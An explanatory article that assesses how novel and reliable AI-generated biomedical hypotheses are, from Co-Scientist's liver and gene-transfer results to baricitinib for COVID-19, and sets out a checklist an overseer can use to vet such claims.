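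The long chemical name in the title of the 2015 paper is another name for vorinostat, as is its abbreviation, SAHA. Anyone checking whether a link is new has to search for every name of a drug, just as they would search for both "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon". Searching for the drug's class, HDAC inhibitors, also matters because another review, *Epigenetics in Liver Fibrosis*, traces experiments with these drugs in liver fibrosis back to 1999.

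BRD4 had even stronger support. *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis*, a 2017 review, describes a genetic screen in which stellate cells needed BRD4 to respond to TGFβ. It also reports that three BRD4 inhibitors, including JQ1, reduced the activity of nearly 30 fibrosis-related genes. Guan and colleagues tested JQ1 again. JQ1 has also prevented and reversed liver fibrosis in mice, according to a 2024 review titled *BRD4*.

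Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* (*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*) that the drugs Co-Scientist suggested were well established as antifibrotic and that "there is nothing new here". Shuang Wang, a liver researcher at Mount Sinai, called the suggestions "pretty common sense". Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's developers, replied that things can look obvious in hindsight.

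O'Reilly seems right about novelty. Direct evidence for both successful targets had already been published, so the experiments were closer to replications than to tests of a hidden link. Vorinostat had received little attention as a liver drug, though, and it is still useful for a system to find neglected results and get someone to repeat them in better models. But an overseer can't use its success rate on such links to predict how it would do on links that nobody has studied.

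### How much of the gene-transfer result was in print

Co-Scientist's best-known success involved no new experiment. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and sometimes carry genes for antibiotic resistance. To spread, the DNA needs a protein shell to travel in and a tail that attaches to the next bacterium. Many of these pieces take both from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One family makes its own shells but uses phage tails, which usually attach to only a few bacterial species. Penadés's group wanted to know how this family had reached so many.

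He, Patkowski and colleagues had already found that the shells pick up tails from the phages of different species. Before publishing this result in *Cell* (2025), they put the question to Co-Scientist. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced in two days, was that the elements use the tails of diverse phages to widen their range of hosts.

The system didn't see the unpublished experiments, and Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) notes that the researchers were keeping the results confidential because of a pending patent. But it did receive an earlier paper by the same group, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*. That paper had shown that the elements make everything they need except tails, and that members of the family occur in very different kinds of bacteria. The premises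 were therefore already in print:

- The elements need only a tail from a phage.
- A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

If so, an element that could use many kinds of tail could enter many kinds of bacteria. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits". This is close to a standard example of literature-based discovery.

The unpublished part was where the tails came from. Penadés's group had assumed that the elements could use only tails from phages in the same cell. Co-Scientist correctly proposed that they could take tails from elsewhere. It may have rejected the group's assumption through reasoning or, as New Scientist suggests, overlooked the limitation that had held the researchers back. The other AI systems that the team tried did not produce the right hypothesis.

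The result is better evidence of reasoning than the liver study, since the answer was not in the literature. But it is poor evidence of reliability, because the researchers chose one question, knew its answer, and supplied the most relevant paper. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper".

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, the FutureHouse system, goes further than Co-Scientist by analyzing the experimental results and using them to choose what to test next. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin used the literature to propose that treatment should help the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the light-sensing cells, clear away debris. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cultured cells.

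One drug that worked was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. After analyzing that result, Robin suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, another Rho kinase inhibitor. Ripasudil also increased the uptake of debris. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and the results pointed to ABCA1, a protein that pumps fats out of cells, as a possible new target.

Ripasudil's success is therefore not independent evidence that Robin can make correct inferences from the literature. Once Y-27632 had worked, a pharmacologist would expect a second drug that blocks the same enzyme to work too. Testing such a drug is sensible research, but adding up the hits from both sets of tests would overstate how well Robin predicts from papers alone.

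The announcements also leave out how many drugs the laboratory tested, so an overseer can't calculate a hit rate from them. For example, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, mentions one drug candidate but doesn't give the total tested.

Ripasudil itself may never have been proposed for the disease before, as the press release states, but blocking Rho kinase had been. Zandi and colleagues reported in 2015 that a Rho kinase inhibitor reduced abnormal blood vessel growth in a mouse model of macular degeneration. They were studying immune cells and the "wet" form of the disease, so the mechanism Robin proposed was different.

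Patients in Japan already use ripasudil eye drops for glaucoma. The drops act at the front of the eye, but macular degeneration damages the retina, at the back. Researchers would have to show that enough of the drug reaches the retina before the result in cultured cells could matter to patients.

### Drug pairs for breast cancer

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, without a team of agents, to propose pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that together would harm a line of breast cancer cells more than a line of non-cancerous breast cells. They argued that a model's inventions, usually called hallucinations, can be useful here because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it doesn't follow from anything the model has read.

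Researchers first tested 12 drug pairs proposed by GPT-4. Three had higher synergy scores than the positive controls, which are combinations expected to work. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive synergy scores.

The success rates before and after feedback, 25% and 75%, aren't comparable because they use different standards. The earlier pairs had to beat the positive controls, while the later ones only had to score above zero. Even with a single standard, there were too few pairs to establish whether feedback helped. If it made no difference and the six successes fell at random among the 16 pairs, at least three of the last four would succeed about 12% of the time.

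Positive controls are an unusually demanding comparison, so the three drug pairs that outperformed them deserve further study. But this result doesn't show how often random pairs of approved drugs would also outperform them.

### What a hit rate can show

A hit rate is the share of tested proposals that worked. When only five drugs are tested and three work, the true rate is still very uncertain. The exact 95% interval, which contains every true rate reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. Three or more of the five drugs would work only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 14.7%, and three or fewer would be equally unlikely if it were 94.7%.

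| Test | Worked | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RNA-binding proteins in ALS, Watson's top ten | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| Leukemia drugs, with expert feedback | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Leukemia drugs, without expert feedback | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Liver fibrosis targets chosen by Co-Scientist | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Liver fibrosis targets chosen by Peltz | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Breast cancer drug pairs, before feedback | 3 of 12 | 5% to 57% |
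| Breast cancer drug pairs, after feedback | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

Larger tests give much narrower intervals. Jones describes a different kind of project, in which a Stanford system of AI agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to stick to a variant of the COVID-19 virus. Two of them did, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 8%.

The intervals also assume that the tested proposals are a random sample of the proposals of interest, but none of these samples were random. The leukemia figure applies at best to other drugs that similar experts would pick from a similar list, not to everything Co-Scientist proposes. The hit rate can therefore be high among the few candidates that reach a laboratory even if it is low across all candidates.

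#### The missing comparison

Even a precise hit rate means little without knowing how often other drugs succeed in the same assay. Many drugs slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish at some concentration, particularly drugs developed to treat cancer, such as binimetinib. The table shows how often at least three of five drugs would work if the AI's choices were no better than the comparison group:

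| Hit rate in the comparison group | Chance that at least 3 of 5 work |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |

Three successes out of five would be strong evidence that the selection had helped if only 5% of comparison drugs worked, but unremarkable if 40% did. The main paper on Co-Scientist doesn't report this rate for leukemia, so readers can't tell which row applies.

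The hit rate depends on what counts as a hit. If a drug has an independent 10% chance of affecting each cell line, it has a 34% chance of affecting at least one of four. Raising the drug's concentration or lowering the threshold for a hit would increase the rate further, for good and bad proposals alike.

The best comparison group depends on the question. Comparing the selected drugs with approved drugs chosen at random would show whether the system and the experts together do better than chance. Comparing them with drugs the same experts choose without the system would show what the system adds, which matters more to a funder deciding whether to pay for it. In either case, the testing should be blind.

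Such a study would need more drugs than any of these teams tested. Researchers would need about 42 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 60% and 30%. Laboratories routinely screen far more compounds than that against cancer cells, so the obstacle is probably not technical.

Selective reporting makes the comparison more important. Suppose ten teams each test five drugs, and the true hit rate is 20% for all of them. There is a 45% chance that at least one team gets three or more successes. If that team publishes and the others don't, readers will see a hit rate of at least 60%. The developers of these systems benefit from successful tests, and Google paid for the tests in Peltz's laboratory. That is a reason to ask about unpublished results, though not to doubt the published measurements.

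### Why activity in cells is a weak sign of benefit

A drug that kills leukemia cells in a dish must also reach them in a patient at a tolerable dose and keep working after the cancer adapts. Gottweis and colleagues call their cell experiments a check on viability, not a replacement for animal studies and trials. They also list reasons a drug could fail later, including poor absorption, off-target effects, and resistance caused by the tissue around the cancer.

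A drug proposed by AI can succeed in a laboratory test and still be unsuitable for patients. Cerivastatin killed leukemia cells, but its manufacturer had withdrawn it from the market in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle breakdown in some patients, so a doctor could not simply prescribe it for a new purpose. An assay that measures only the survival of leukemia cells cannot detect harm to muscle.

Binimetinib looked even better in the laboratory. In three of the four leukemia lines, it halved growth at concentrations as low as 2 nM, far below what the control cells tolerated. But the earlier phase II trial found limited benefit when patients took it alone. Those patients had heavily treated leukemia that had returned or resisted other drugs. They also had RAS mutations, which should make a drug like binimetinib more likely to work.

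Co-Scientist suggested getting around this by giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients, whose leukemia might respond differently. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the cell experiments didn't test it. In a later analysis of how to use the drug, the system recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, because it avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs. Gottweis and colleagues present this as a success, although the trial had found that binimetinib did little to help similar patients.

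The liver experiments leave similar gaps. Guan and colleagues added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but most patients who need treatment already have scars. Google DeepMind reports that vorinostat "blocked 91% of a damage response". In the paper, the 91% refers to genes where TGFβ had changed how tightly the DNA was packed. A BRD4 inhibitor achieved only 43% on the same measure and still blocked fibrosis in the cell clusters, so the percentage doesn't reliably predict fibrosis in the dish or in a patient.

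## What happened in clinical trials

A randomized trial measures what happens to patients, so it can detect a benefit or harm even when nobody proposed the mechanism behind it. Trials have tested four well-known links associated with this kind of search: fish oil for Raynaud's disease, magnesium for migraine, estrogen for Alzheimer's disease and baricitinib for COVID-19. Only baricitinib has clearly helped patients. Doctors have also treated individual patients with drugs that an AI system ranked highly.

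### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Primary Raynaud's occurs by itself, while secondary Raynaud's accompanies another disease, often systemic sclerosis, which can also damage the blood vessels. The trial that Swanson cited as verification, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, included both forms. Researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They then exposed the patients to cold water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in one finger.

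After six weeks, the median time in the fish oil group had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. But this compares the group with its own starting point, and patients can improve for other reasons, such as warmer weather.

The comparison with olive oil involved even fewer patients. Among those with primary Raynaud's, the cold test triggered an attack at the start but not at a later visit in 5 of 11 patients on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil. The published p-value is 0.05, but Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small numbers, gives 0.16. Finger blood pressure in the coldest water was 32 mm Hg higher on fish oil (p = 0.02).

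The researchers concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary but not secondary Raynaud's. At least 20 of the 32 patients had the primary form, so at most 12 had the secondary form, divided between two treatments. That is too few to rule out a useful effect for them. A real difference is still plausible, since fish oil might do little for blood vessels that another disease has already damaged.

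These results are also surrogates for what patients care about, which is how often attacks occur and how bad they are. The standard drugs, calcium channel blockers, have at least some evidence on these outcomes. In *ESVM guidelines*, Belch, Carlizza and colleagues (2017) cite a review of seven trials with 296 patients, in which these drugs prevented about 1.7 attacks a week compared with placebo. The guideline's treatment section doesn't mention fish oil.

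Later evidence has not strengthened the case. A meta-analysis, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), included three trials of essential fatty acids for Raynaud's and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements studied. But essential fatty acids are a broader category than fish oil. For example, *Clinical aspects of the use of gamma linolenic acid in systemic sclerosis* (1996) describes a six-month trial of a different fatty acid in 25 patients, which found no significant difference in blood flow after warming or cooling. These trials therefore neither support nor refute the fish oil link.

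*Rethinking Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain* (Frech, Frech and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four sets of treatment recommendations and found that they concentrate on drugs that widen blood vessels. *Modern Approaches to Raynaud's Phenomenon* (Madura, Gawin and colleagues, 2026) describes omega-3 fatty acids, found in fish oil, as a biologically plausible treatment that lacks high-quality clinical evidence.

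Another recent review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, is more positive. It says "some studies suggest" fish oil reduces the severity of symptoms, but it cites only the 1989 trial for this, and that trial's main results were about the onset of attacks in cold water. A program that extracted this sentence as a premise would have a stronger claim than the trial supports.

The fish oil link is only partly confirmed. One small trial in patients with primary Raynaud's found the physiological effect that Swanson predicted. Later research hasn't shown that fish oil gives patients fewer or milder attacks.

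### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson published eleven connections between magnesium and migraine that he had found by reading. One was that magnesium acts as a natural calcium channel blocker, a type of drug doctors were already using to prevent migraine. Another was that low magnesium makes it easier to trigger spreading depression, a wave of disrupted activity across the brain's surface that researchers associate with migraine.

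In a trial reported in *Magnesium prophylaxis of menstrual migraine* (1991), 20 women took either 360 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo during the second half of two menstrual cycles. Pain scores fell in both groups but ended lower in the magnesium group, which was also the only one to have fewer days with headache.

Two larger trials in 1996 had conflicting results. *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996) reports on 81 patients who took 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last four weeks, attacks had fallen by 41.6% on magnesium and 15.8% on placebo. Patients averaged 3.6 attacks a month at the start, so magnesium prevented roughly one more attack a month than placebo did.

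The other trial, *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996), was designed for 150 patients but stopped after an interim analysis of 69. Its main measure was the number of patients whose attacks became at least 50% shorter or less intense. Ten of 35 patients on magnesium met this standard, as did 10 of 34 on placebo. Magnesium didn't reduce the number of attacks either. Among patients on magnesium, 46% reported side effects, mostly mild ones such as diarrhea, compared with 24% on placebo.

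The second result doesn't disprove the first. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in response runs from about 22 percentage points in favor of placebo to 21 in favor of magnesium. The trials also used different magnesium salts, and the trial that stopped early used a dose about a sixth lower. Patients in that trial may have absorbed less of the magnesium.

A doctor who favors the treatment gives another explanation in New York Headache Center's *More magnesium, fewer migraines* (2019): up to half of people with migraine lack magnesium, but trials gave it to everyone, including those who had enough. If half the patients were deficient and only they benefited, the average effect would be half the effect in deficient patients, and a trial could easily miss it. To test this, researchers would have to measure magnesium before treatment and compare the effect in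 patients with low and normal levels.

In the 1991 trial, supplements raised magnesium inside two types of white blood cell but not in blood plasma, so a plasma test might not identify the patients who would benefit.

*Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* (2018), a systematic review, found five suitable trials. One of the two best-designed trials and two of the three weaker ones were positive. The reviewers graded magnesium "possibly effective" and considered 600 mg a day of magnesium dicitrate a safe and inexpensive option. That grade is lower than the "probably effective" that the New York doctor quotes from earlier American guidelines.

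The American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society published an updated guideline on migraine prevention medications for adults in August 2026 (American Academy of Neurology, 2026). The recommendations that Guideline Central (2026) reproduces don't mention magnesium. Since they cover "pharmacologic" treatment, supplements may have been outside their scope.

Magnesium has better support than fish oil because two of these trials found an improvement in something patients notice. The link may well be true, at least for some patients, but most people would not call it confirmed when one trial was negative and magnesium is graded "possibly effective".

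### Estrogen and Alzheimer's disease

Estrogen appears on lists of links found by literature-based discovery, and the best-known trial of it ended badly. The idea was already popular, so the trial does not show that the method produced a dangerous idea.

Epidemiological studies had already suggested that estrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease when Smalheiser and Swanson (1996) wrote *Linking estrogen to Alzheimer's disease*. They used Arrowsmith to run a closed search for biological processes that could explain this possible link, and suggested that several deserved neuroscientists' attention, including estrogen's antioxidant activity.

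Observational studies over the next year or so made the belief look stronger. Ming-Xin Tang and colleagues followed 1,124 older women in New York and reported in *The Lancet* in 1996 that 5.8% of those who had used estrogen developed Alzheimer's disease, compared with 16.3% of those who had not. The Scientist described the study as widely cited and a source of hope that estrogen could delay the disease. *A prospective study of estrogen replacement therapy* (1997) followed 472 women for up to 16 years, and Johns Hopkins' *Estrogen Use May Reduce Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (1997) gives its result as a 54% lower relative risk among users.

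The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study tested this belief on women aged 65 or older. In the part published in 2003, 4,532 women took either estrogen plus a progestin (a synthetic form of the hormone progesterone) or a placebo. After an average of four years, 40 of the 2,229 women on hormones had developed probable dementia, compared with 21 of the 2,303 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 2.05 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.48), and there were about 23 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women treated.

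In a separate part of the study, women who had had a hysterectomy took either estrogen alone or a placebo. Of 2,947 women, 28 on estrogen and 19 on placebo developed probable dementia. The hazard ratio of 1.49 (confidence interval 0.83 to 2.66) could be due to chance, but it does not support the protective effect that the observational studies suggested.

Those studies may have reached the wrong conclusion because women who chose hormone therapy tended to be healthier, better educated and in closer contact with doctors. Some researchers instead think that estrogen protects the brain only if a woman starts it around menopause, and most women in the trial began much later. To settle this, a trial would have to follow women from their early fifties until dementia became common, which would take decades.

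However, after 18 years of follow-up, women assigned to estrogen alone were 26% less likely than the placebo group to have died of Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. The combined treatment made no clear difference. Deaths from dementia were one of many outcomes in that analysis, so this is weak evidence of protection.

The trial didn't test what Smalheiser and Swanson had proposed. For instance, estrogen could act as an antioxidant in the brain and still raise the risk of dementia through its effects on blood vessels. But Smalheiser and Swanson's search looked only for connections, so it could not have shown that the protective effect was doubtful.

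Developers still use the pairing of estrogen and Alzheimer's disease as a test case. Preiss and Stevenson, for example, included it among the seven discoveries they tried to repeat. A system that proposes estrogen for the disease therefore passes the test, although combined hormone therapy doubled the risk of dementia in the main trial.

### Baricitinib and COVID-19

The most successful case began in early 2020 at BenevolentAI, a London company with a large knowledge graph built partly from published papers. Its researchers looked for approved drugs that might stop the new coronavirus from entering lung cells. The virus was thought to enter by endocytosis, in which the cell membrane folds inward around a particle. A human enzyme called AAK1 helps to control this process, so a drug that blocked AAK1 might keep the virus out:

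baricitinib → less AAK1 activity → less virus entering cells

The graph contained 378 compounds that inhibit AAK1. Doctors could already prescribe 47 of them, and six blocked the enzyme strongly. Some of the six were cancer drugs with serious side effects. The researchers preferred baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis pill that patients tolerate better and whose level in the blood at ordinary doses is high enough to block AAK1. It also blocks enzymes called Janus kinases, which transmit inflammatory signals. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet* that doctors test whether baricitinib could reduce both viral entry and inflammation.

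Three large trials in hospital patients followed:

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Main result | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (2020) | 1,033 | Placebo; everyone also received the antiviral remdesivir | Median recovery in 7 days, against 8 | 5.1%, against 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER (2021) | 1,525 | Placebo; everyone also received usual care, mostly including steroids | 27.8% needed more breathing support or died, against 30.5% | 8%, against 13% |
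| RECOVERY (2022) | 8,156 | Usual care without a placebo | Deaths, as in the next column | 12%, against 14% |

None of the three baricitinib trials is convincing alone. ACTT-2 found a one-day gain in median recovery time, but its difference in deaths could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal but found a large reduction in deaths. RECOVERY, which was designed to measure deaths and had more than five times as many patients, found a smaller reduction of about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated. A meta-analysis in the RECOVERY paper combined nine trials of baricitinib or other drugs that block Janus kinases, with almost 12,000 patients in total, and found that these drugs as a group reduced deaths by about 20%.

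The link between baricitinib and COVID-19 is confirmed. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2022 for certain hospital patients with COVID-19.

The proposed mechanism is much less certain. Baricitinib's benefit may come entirely from reducing inflammation. Dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses inflammation, also reduces deaths among patients who need oxygen. Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug, blocks Janus kinases but has little effect on AAK1. In a trial of 289 patients in Brazil, 18% of those given tofacitinib died or developed respiratory failure, compared with 29% of those given a placebo.

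If this explanation is right, ruxolitinib should also help, because it blocks the same two Janus kinases as baricitinib. In a trial of 432 patients, 12% of those on ruxolitinib and 12% of those on placebo died or needed a ventilator or intensive care. But only about 50 patients had such an outcome, too few to rule out a benefit as large as baricitinib's.

If baricitinib helped patients only by reducing inflammation, the graph led to it partly for the wrong reason. Researchers might also have found the drug without the graph, since several groups soon tested other drugs that block Janus kinases. BenevolentAI still deserves credit for naming a specific, available drug within weeks of the virus's discovery.

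### Other computer-proposed drugs for COVID-19

Many research groups used computers to propose COVID-19 drugs in 2020, and most of those drugs never became treatments. Three that reached randomized trials show how differently such proposals can turn out:

| Drug | Computational argument | Trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Atazanavir (for HIV) | A neural network predicted that it would bind strongly to an enzyme the virus needs | Viral load fell no faster than on placebo (64 patients against 58, in Brazil) |
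| Nelfinavir (for HIV) | A simulation predicted that it would block the same enzyme | Patients took a median of 8 days to clear the virus with or without it (123 patients, in Japan) |
| Hydroxychloroquine (for malaria and lupus) | A map of the human proteins that the virus binds pointed to a group of drugs that included it | 27% died, against 25% with usual care (4,716 patients, in RECOVERY) |

The comparison with baricitinib is inexact. The predictions for atazanavir and nelfinavir came from models of how molecules fit together, not from connections between papers. The map behind the hydroxychloroquine proposal came from new laboratory experiments, and doctors were already giving patients the drug before the map appeared. Hydroxychloroquine's failure is stronger evidence that a plausible antiviral mechanism doesn't guarantee an effective drug than it is evidence against any one type of software.

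All three proposals relied on stopping the virus, as did BenevolentAI's original argument about AAK1. Baricitinib also had a second possible route to the same outcome. An overseer might reasonably prefer a candidate with two routes, provided that each has its own evidence and they don't share a faulty premise.

### Adalimumab in one patient with Castleman disease

Idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease is a rare immune disorder that can cause severe inflammation and organ failure. Siltuximab is the only drug approved for it in the US, and many patients don't respond to it. A team led by the University of Pennsylvania used machine learning to rank existing drugs as possible treatments. Penn Today reports that adalimumab ranked first out of about 4,000 drugs, while Global Genes gives the number as 3,000.

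Adalimumab blocks TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation, and doctors prescribe it for arthritis and Crohn's disease. Besides the ranking, researchers had evidence of increased TNF signaling in the disease, as the Castleman Disease Collaborative Network's *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (2025) explains. According to The ASCO Post, patients' immune cells, when activated, produced more TNF than those of healthy people.

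The team then gave adalimumab to a patient who had not responded to several earlier treatments and was entering hospice care. The patient went into remission. David Fajgenbaum, the senior author, said in a Penn Medicine statement that the remission had lasted almost two years, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports two and a half years.

One case can be strong evidence when the outcome without the treatment is nearly certain. A patient who is dying despite several treatments rarely recovers for years on their own, whereas someone with Raynaud's may have a good month for no apparent reason. The recovery therefore makes it more likely that adalimumab can work in this disease. However, doctors can't rule out a delayed effect of an earlier treatment. They would usually check by stopping the drug to see whether the disease returns, but that could kill the patient.

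One recovery can't show how often the drug works. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The recovery also can't show that the ranking was good, because nobody treated similar patients with drugs that ranked tenth or five-hundredth.

The number of unpublished attempts matters as much. Suppose 5% of such patients would recover regardless of which drug they received next. If doctors tried AI-ranked drugs on 20 of them, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would recover, and that recovery would be the case most likely to appear in a journal. For adalimumab, readers would need to know how many other patients received it and how many received other drugs chosen from the same kind of ranking.

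It is also hard to isolate the effect of one treatment when a patient receives several. In March 2025, *The New York Times* described a man with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, who recovered after Fajgenbaum suggested a combination of chemotherapy, immunotherapy and steroids that an AI model had proposed. He also had a stem cell transplant once he was well enough. The combination may have saved his life by making the transplant possible, but his long-term remission can't be credited to it alone.

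In the UBC Faculty of Medicine's *Precision medicine finds lifesaving treatment for rare inflammatory disease*, Fajgenbaum says that more research is needed on the Castleman result. He estimates that a few hundred patients a year in the United States have flare-ups as dangerous as the one in this case. Every Cure, the nonprofit he co-founded to find new uses for existing drugs, and its partners were preparing for clinical trials when they announced the case. With so few patients, a trial would probably need many hospitals, but doctors would learn far more from even 20 or 30 consecutive patients with every outcome reported than from a second success story.

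### Why these cases give no success rate

The number of successes depends on the standard. Fish oil, magnesium, baricitinib and adalimumab all succeeded if any encouraging trial result or recovery is enough, but only baricitinib did if large trials must show that patients do better. Estrogen is hard to count because Smalheiser and Swanson didn't originate the link.

The main problem is how these links came to be tested and remembered, and a stricter definition wouldn't solve it. Fish oil and magnesium are cheap and fairly safe, so a small research group could run a trial. Millions of women were already taking hormones. Baricitinib was already available when hospitals urgently needed treatments. A proposal that required a new drug, or concerned a disease with little research funding, would have been much less likely to reach patients, even if it was just as likely to be true.

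Researchers also prefer to test ideas that already have some evidence, so the tested links are probably better than the untested ones. The links that a company presents as successes may also have been easy to find. BioXcel Therapeutics credits AI with its use of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, for agitation in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. In a trial of 380 agitated patients with bipolar disorder, the higher dose lowered agitation scores by 10.4 points within two hours, compared with 4.9 points on placebo. But hospitals were already using the drug by injection to calm patients in intensive care.

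Discussions of the field's record tend to leave out less dramatic results, and they rarely mention the trial of indomethacin for Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser had also linked this pair, and suggested that the drug might worsen patients' thinking. In the Dutch trial, which had 51 patients and was published in 2008, those on indomethacin declined slightly less over a year than those on placebo, but the difference could easily have been chance. The result neither confirms a benefit nor rules out the harm.

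With enough proposals, some success is likely even without skill. Suppose that 3 of 2,000 approved drugs work against a new disease, and 100 research groups each publish a list of ten drugs chosen at random. The chance that at least one list contains a drug that works is 78%. If each group named only one drug, the chance would fall to 14%. BenevolentAI's early choice of a single drug is therefore more impressive than including that drug in a long list would have been, but it is still one success picked out afterwards from many attempts.

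## How an overseer can check a claim before acting on it

An overseer usually has to judge a candidate link long before a trial has tested it, often to decide whether to pay for such a trial. Some checks take an hour at a desk and others take years. The table lists nine, roughly in order of effort.

| Step | Rough cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim as two premises and a bridge | Minutes | Vague wording, hidden extra premises, a wrong direction | False premises |
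| 2. Open every cited source | Hours | Invented papers, misquotations, retractions | Mistakes in the studies themselves |
| 3. Grade each premise | Hours to days | Weak or indirect studies | A false bridge |
| 4. Search for earlier and contrary papers | Hours to days | Known failures and harms, false claims of novelty | Unpublished results |
| 5. Draw the causal diagram | Hours | Confounders, markers and side effects that somebody can name | Causes nobody has thought of |
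| 6. Ask how many candidates were discarded | An email | A lucky survivor of a large search | Whether this particular link is true |
| 7. Test on independent data | Weeks to months | Patterns peculiar to the original data | Confounders nobody measured |
| 8. Test in the laboratory | Months | Drugs without the predicted biological effect | Failure or harm in patients |
| 9. Run a trial | Years | Lack of benefit, common harms | Rare or late harms |

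The overseer should send the email in step 6 on the first day, since a reply may take weeks. The step is listed sixth because the answer is most useful once a claim has passed the earlier checks.

In an invented example, an AI system reports that an asthma pill called tarvolin could protect the kidneys of people with type 2 diabetes by reducing a protein called M. It cites four papers. The overseer runs a kidney charity's grants program and has to decide whether to fund research on the idea.

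### Checks that need only a desk

The overseer starts by writing the claim as two premises and a bridge, which is the assumption that joins them:

- Premise 1: Tarvolin lowers the blood level of protein M.
- Premise 2: People with diabetes who have more protein M lose kidney function faster.
- Bridge: In people with diabetes, lowering protein M with a safe dose of tarvolin would slow that loss.

No paper has stated the bridge, and it is much stronger than either premise. It requires that protein M cause kidney decline, whereas premise 2 is only that protein M predicts it. The overseer also has to choose an outcome when writing the claim out, because "protect the kidneys" could mean anything from a better blood test to fewer people on dialysis. The overseer chooses the yearly fall in filtration rate, a measure of how much blood the kidneys clean per minute.

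Next, the overseer looks in all four papers for the sentence that supports each premise, reading the full text because abstracts often leave out the dose. The paper on tarvolin describes a randomized trial in 40 healthy volunteers. Protein M fell by 30% in two weeks, but at twice the usual dose. Two of the other papers report studies that followed large groups of people with diabetes. The system presents the fourth as another such study, but it is a review that describes one of the same two groups. Premise 2 is therefore supported by two studies instead of three. None of the papers has a retraction notice.

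The third step is to grade each premise. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used scheme that rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. For questions about the effect of a treatment, randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies
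- results that disagree with one another
- indirectness, meaning that the patients, treatment or outcome differ from the ones in question
- imprecision, usually because the studies were small
- signs that negative results went unpublished

An overseer can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

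The tarvolin trial starts with a rating of high. It loses one level for indirectness, because healthy people took a double dose, and another for imprecision, so premise 1 is rated low.

The rating of premise 2 depends on whether the overseer is grading a prediction or a causal claim. The prediction that people with more protein M do worse could be rated high, because GRADE's guidance on prognosis starts studies of this kind at high. For the causal claim, the same two studies start at low, and confounding could easily bring them down to very low. The bridge depends on the causal claim, so a high rating for the prediction isn't enough to support it.

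GRADE ratings are judgments, and two careful people can disagree by a level. They also don't convert into probabilities, so an overseer can't multiply them along a chain.

The overseer then searches for papers that mention tarvolin and kidney disease together, using every name the drug has had. Next, the overseer looks for evidence of failure or harm by searching for "no effect" and "worsened", looking for unpublished trials that a registry lists as finished, and reading the warnings on the drug's label. Nobody seems to have linked tarvolin to diabetic kidney disease. But one safety study found that it raises blood pressure slightly, and high blood pressure damages kidneys.

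That goes into the causal diagram, along with the most likely confounder:

tarvolin → less protein M → slower kidney damage (the claim)

protein M ← weak kidneys → further loss of kidney function (the confounder)

tarvolin → higher blood pressure → faster kidney damage (the side effect)

Healthy kidneys clear protein M from the blood, so failing kidneys would raise its level even if the protein were harmless. The diagram also implies that if protein M is only a marker, its link with later decline should shrink once researchers adjust for kidney function at the start. One of the two studies made this adjustment, and the link fell by half. But a diagram can include only the causes someone has thought of, so one drawn before the CAST trial would have left out the harm encainide caused.

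Finally, the developer replies to the email that the system scored 6,000 drug-disease pairs, a language model reviewed the top 60, and a pharmacologist picked three. The overseer writes back to ask what happened to the other two picks. If a developer won't give these numbers, it is safer to assume that the search was large and nobody tracked the failures.

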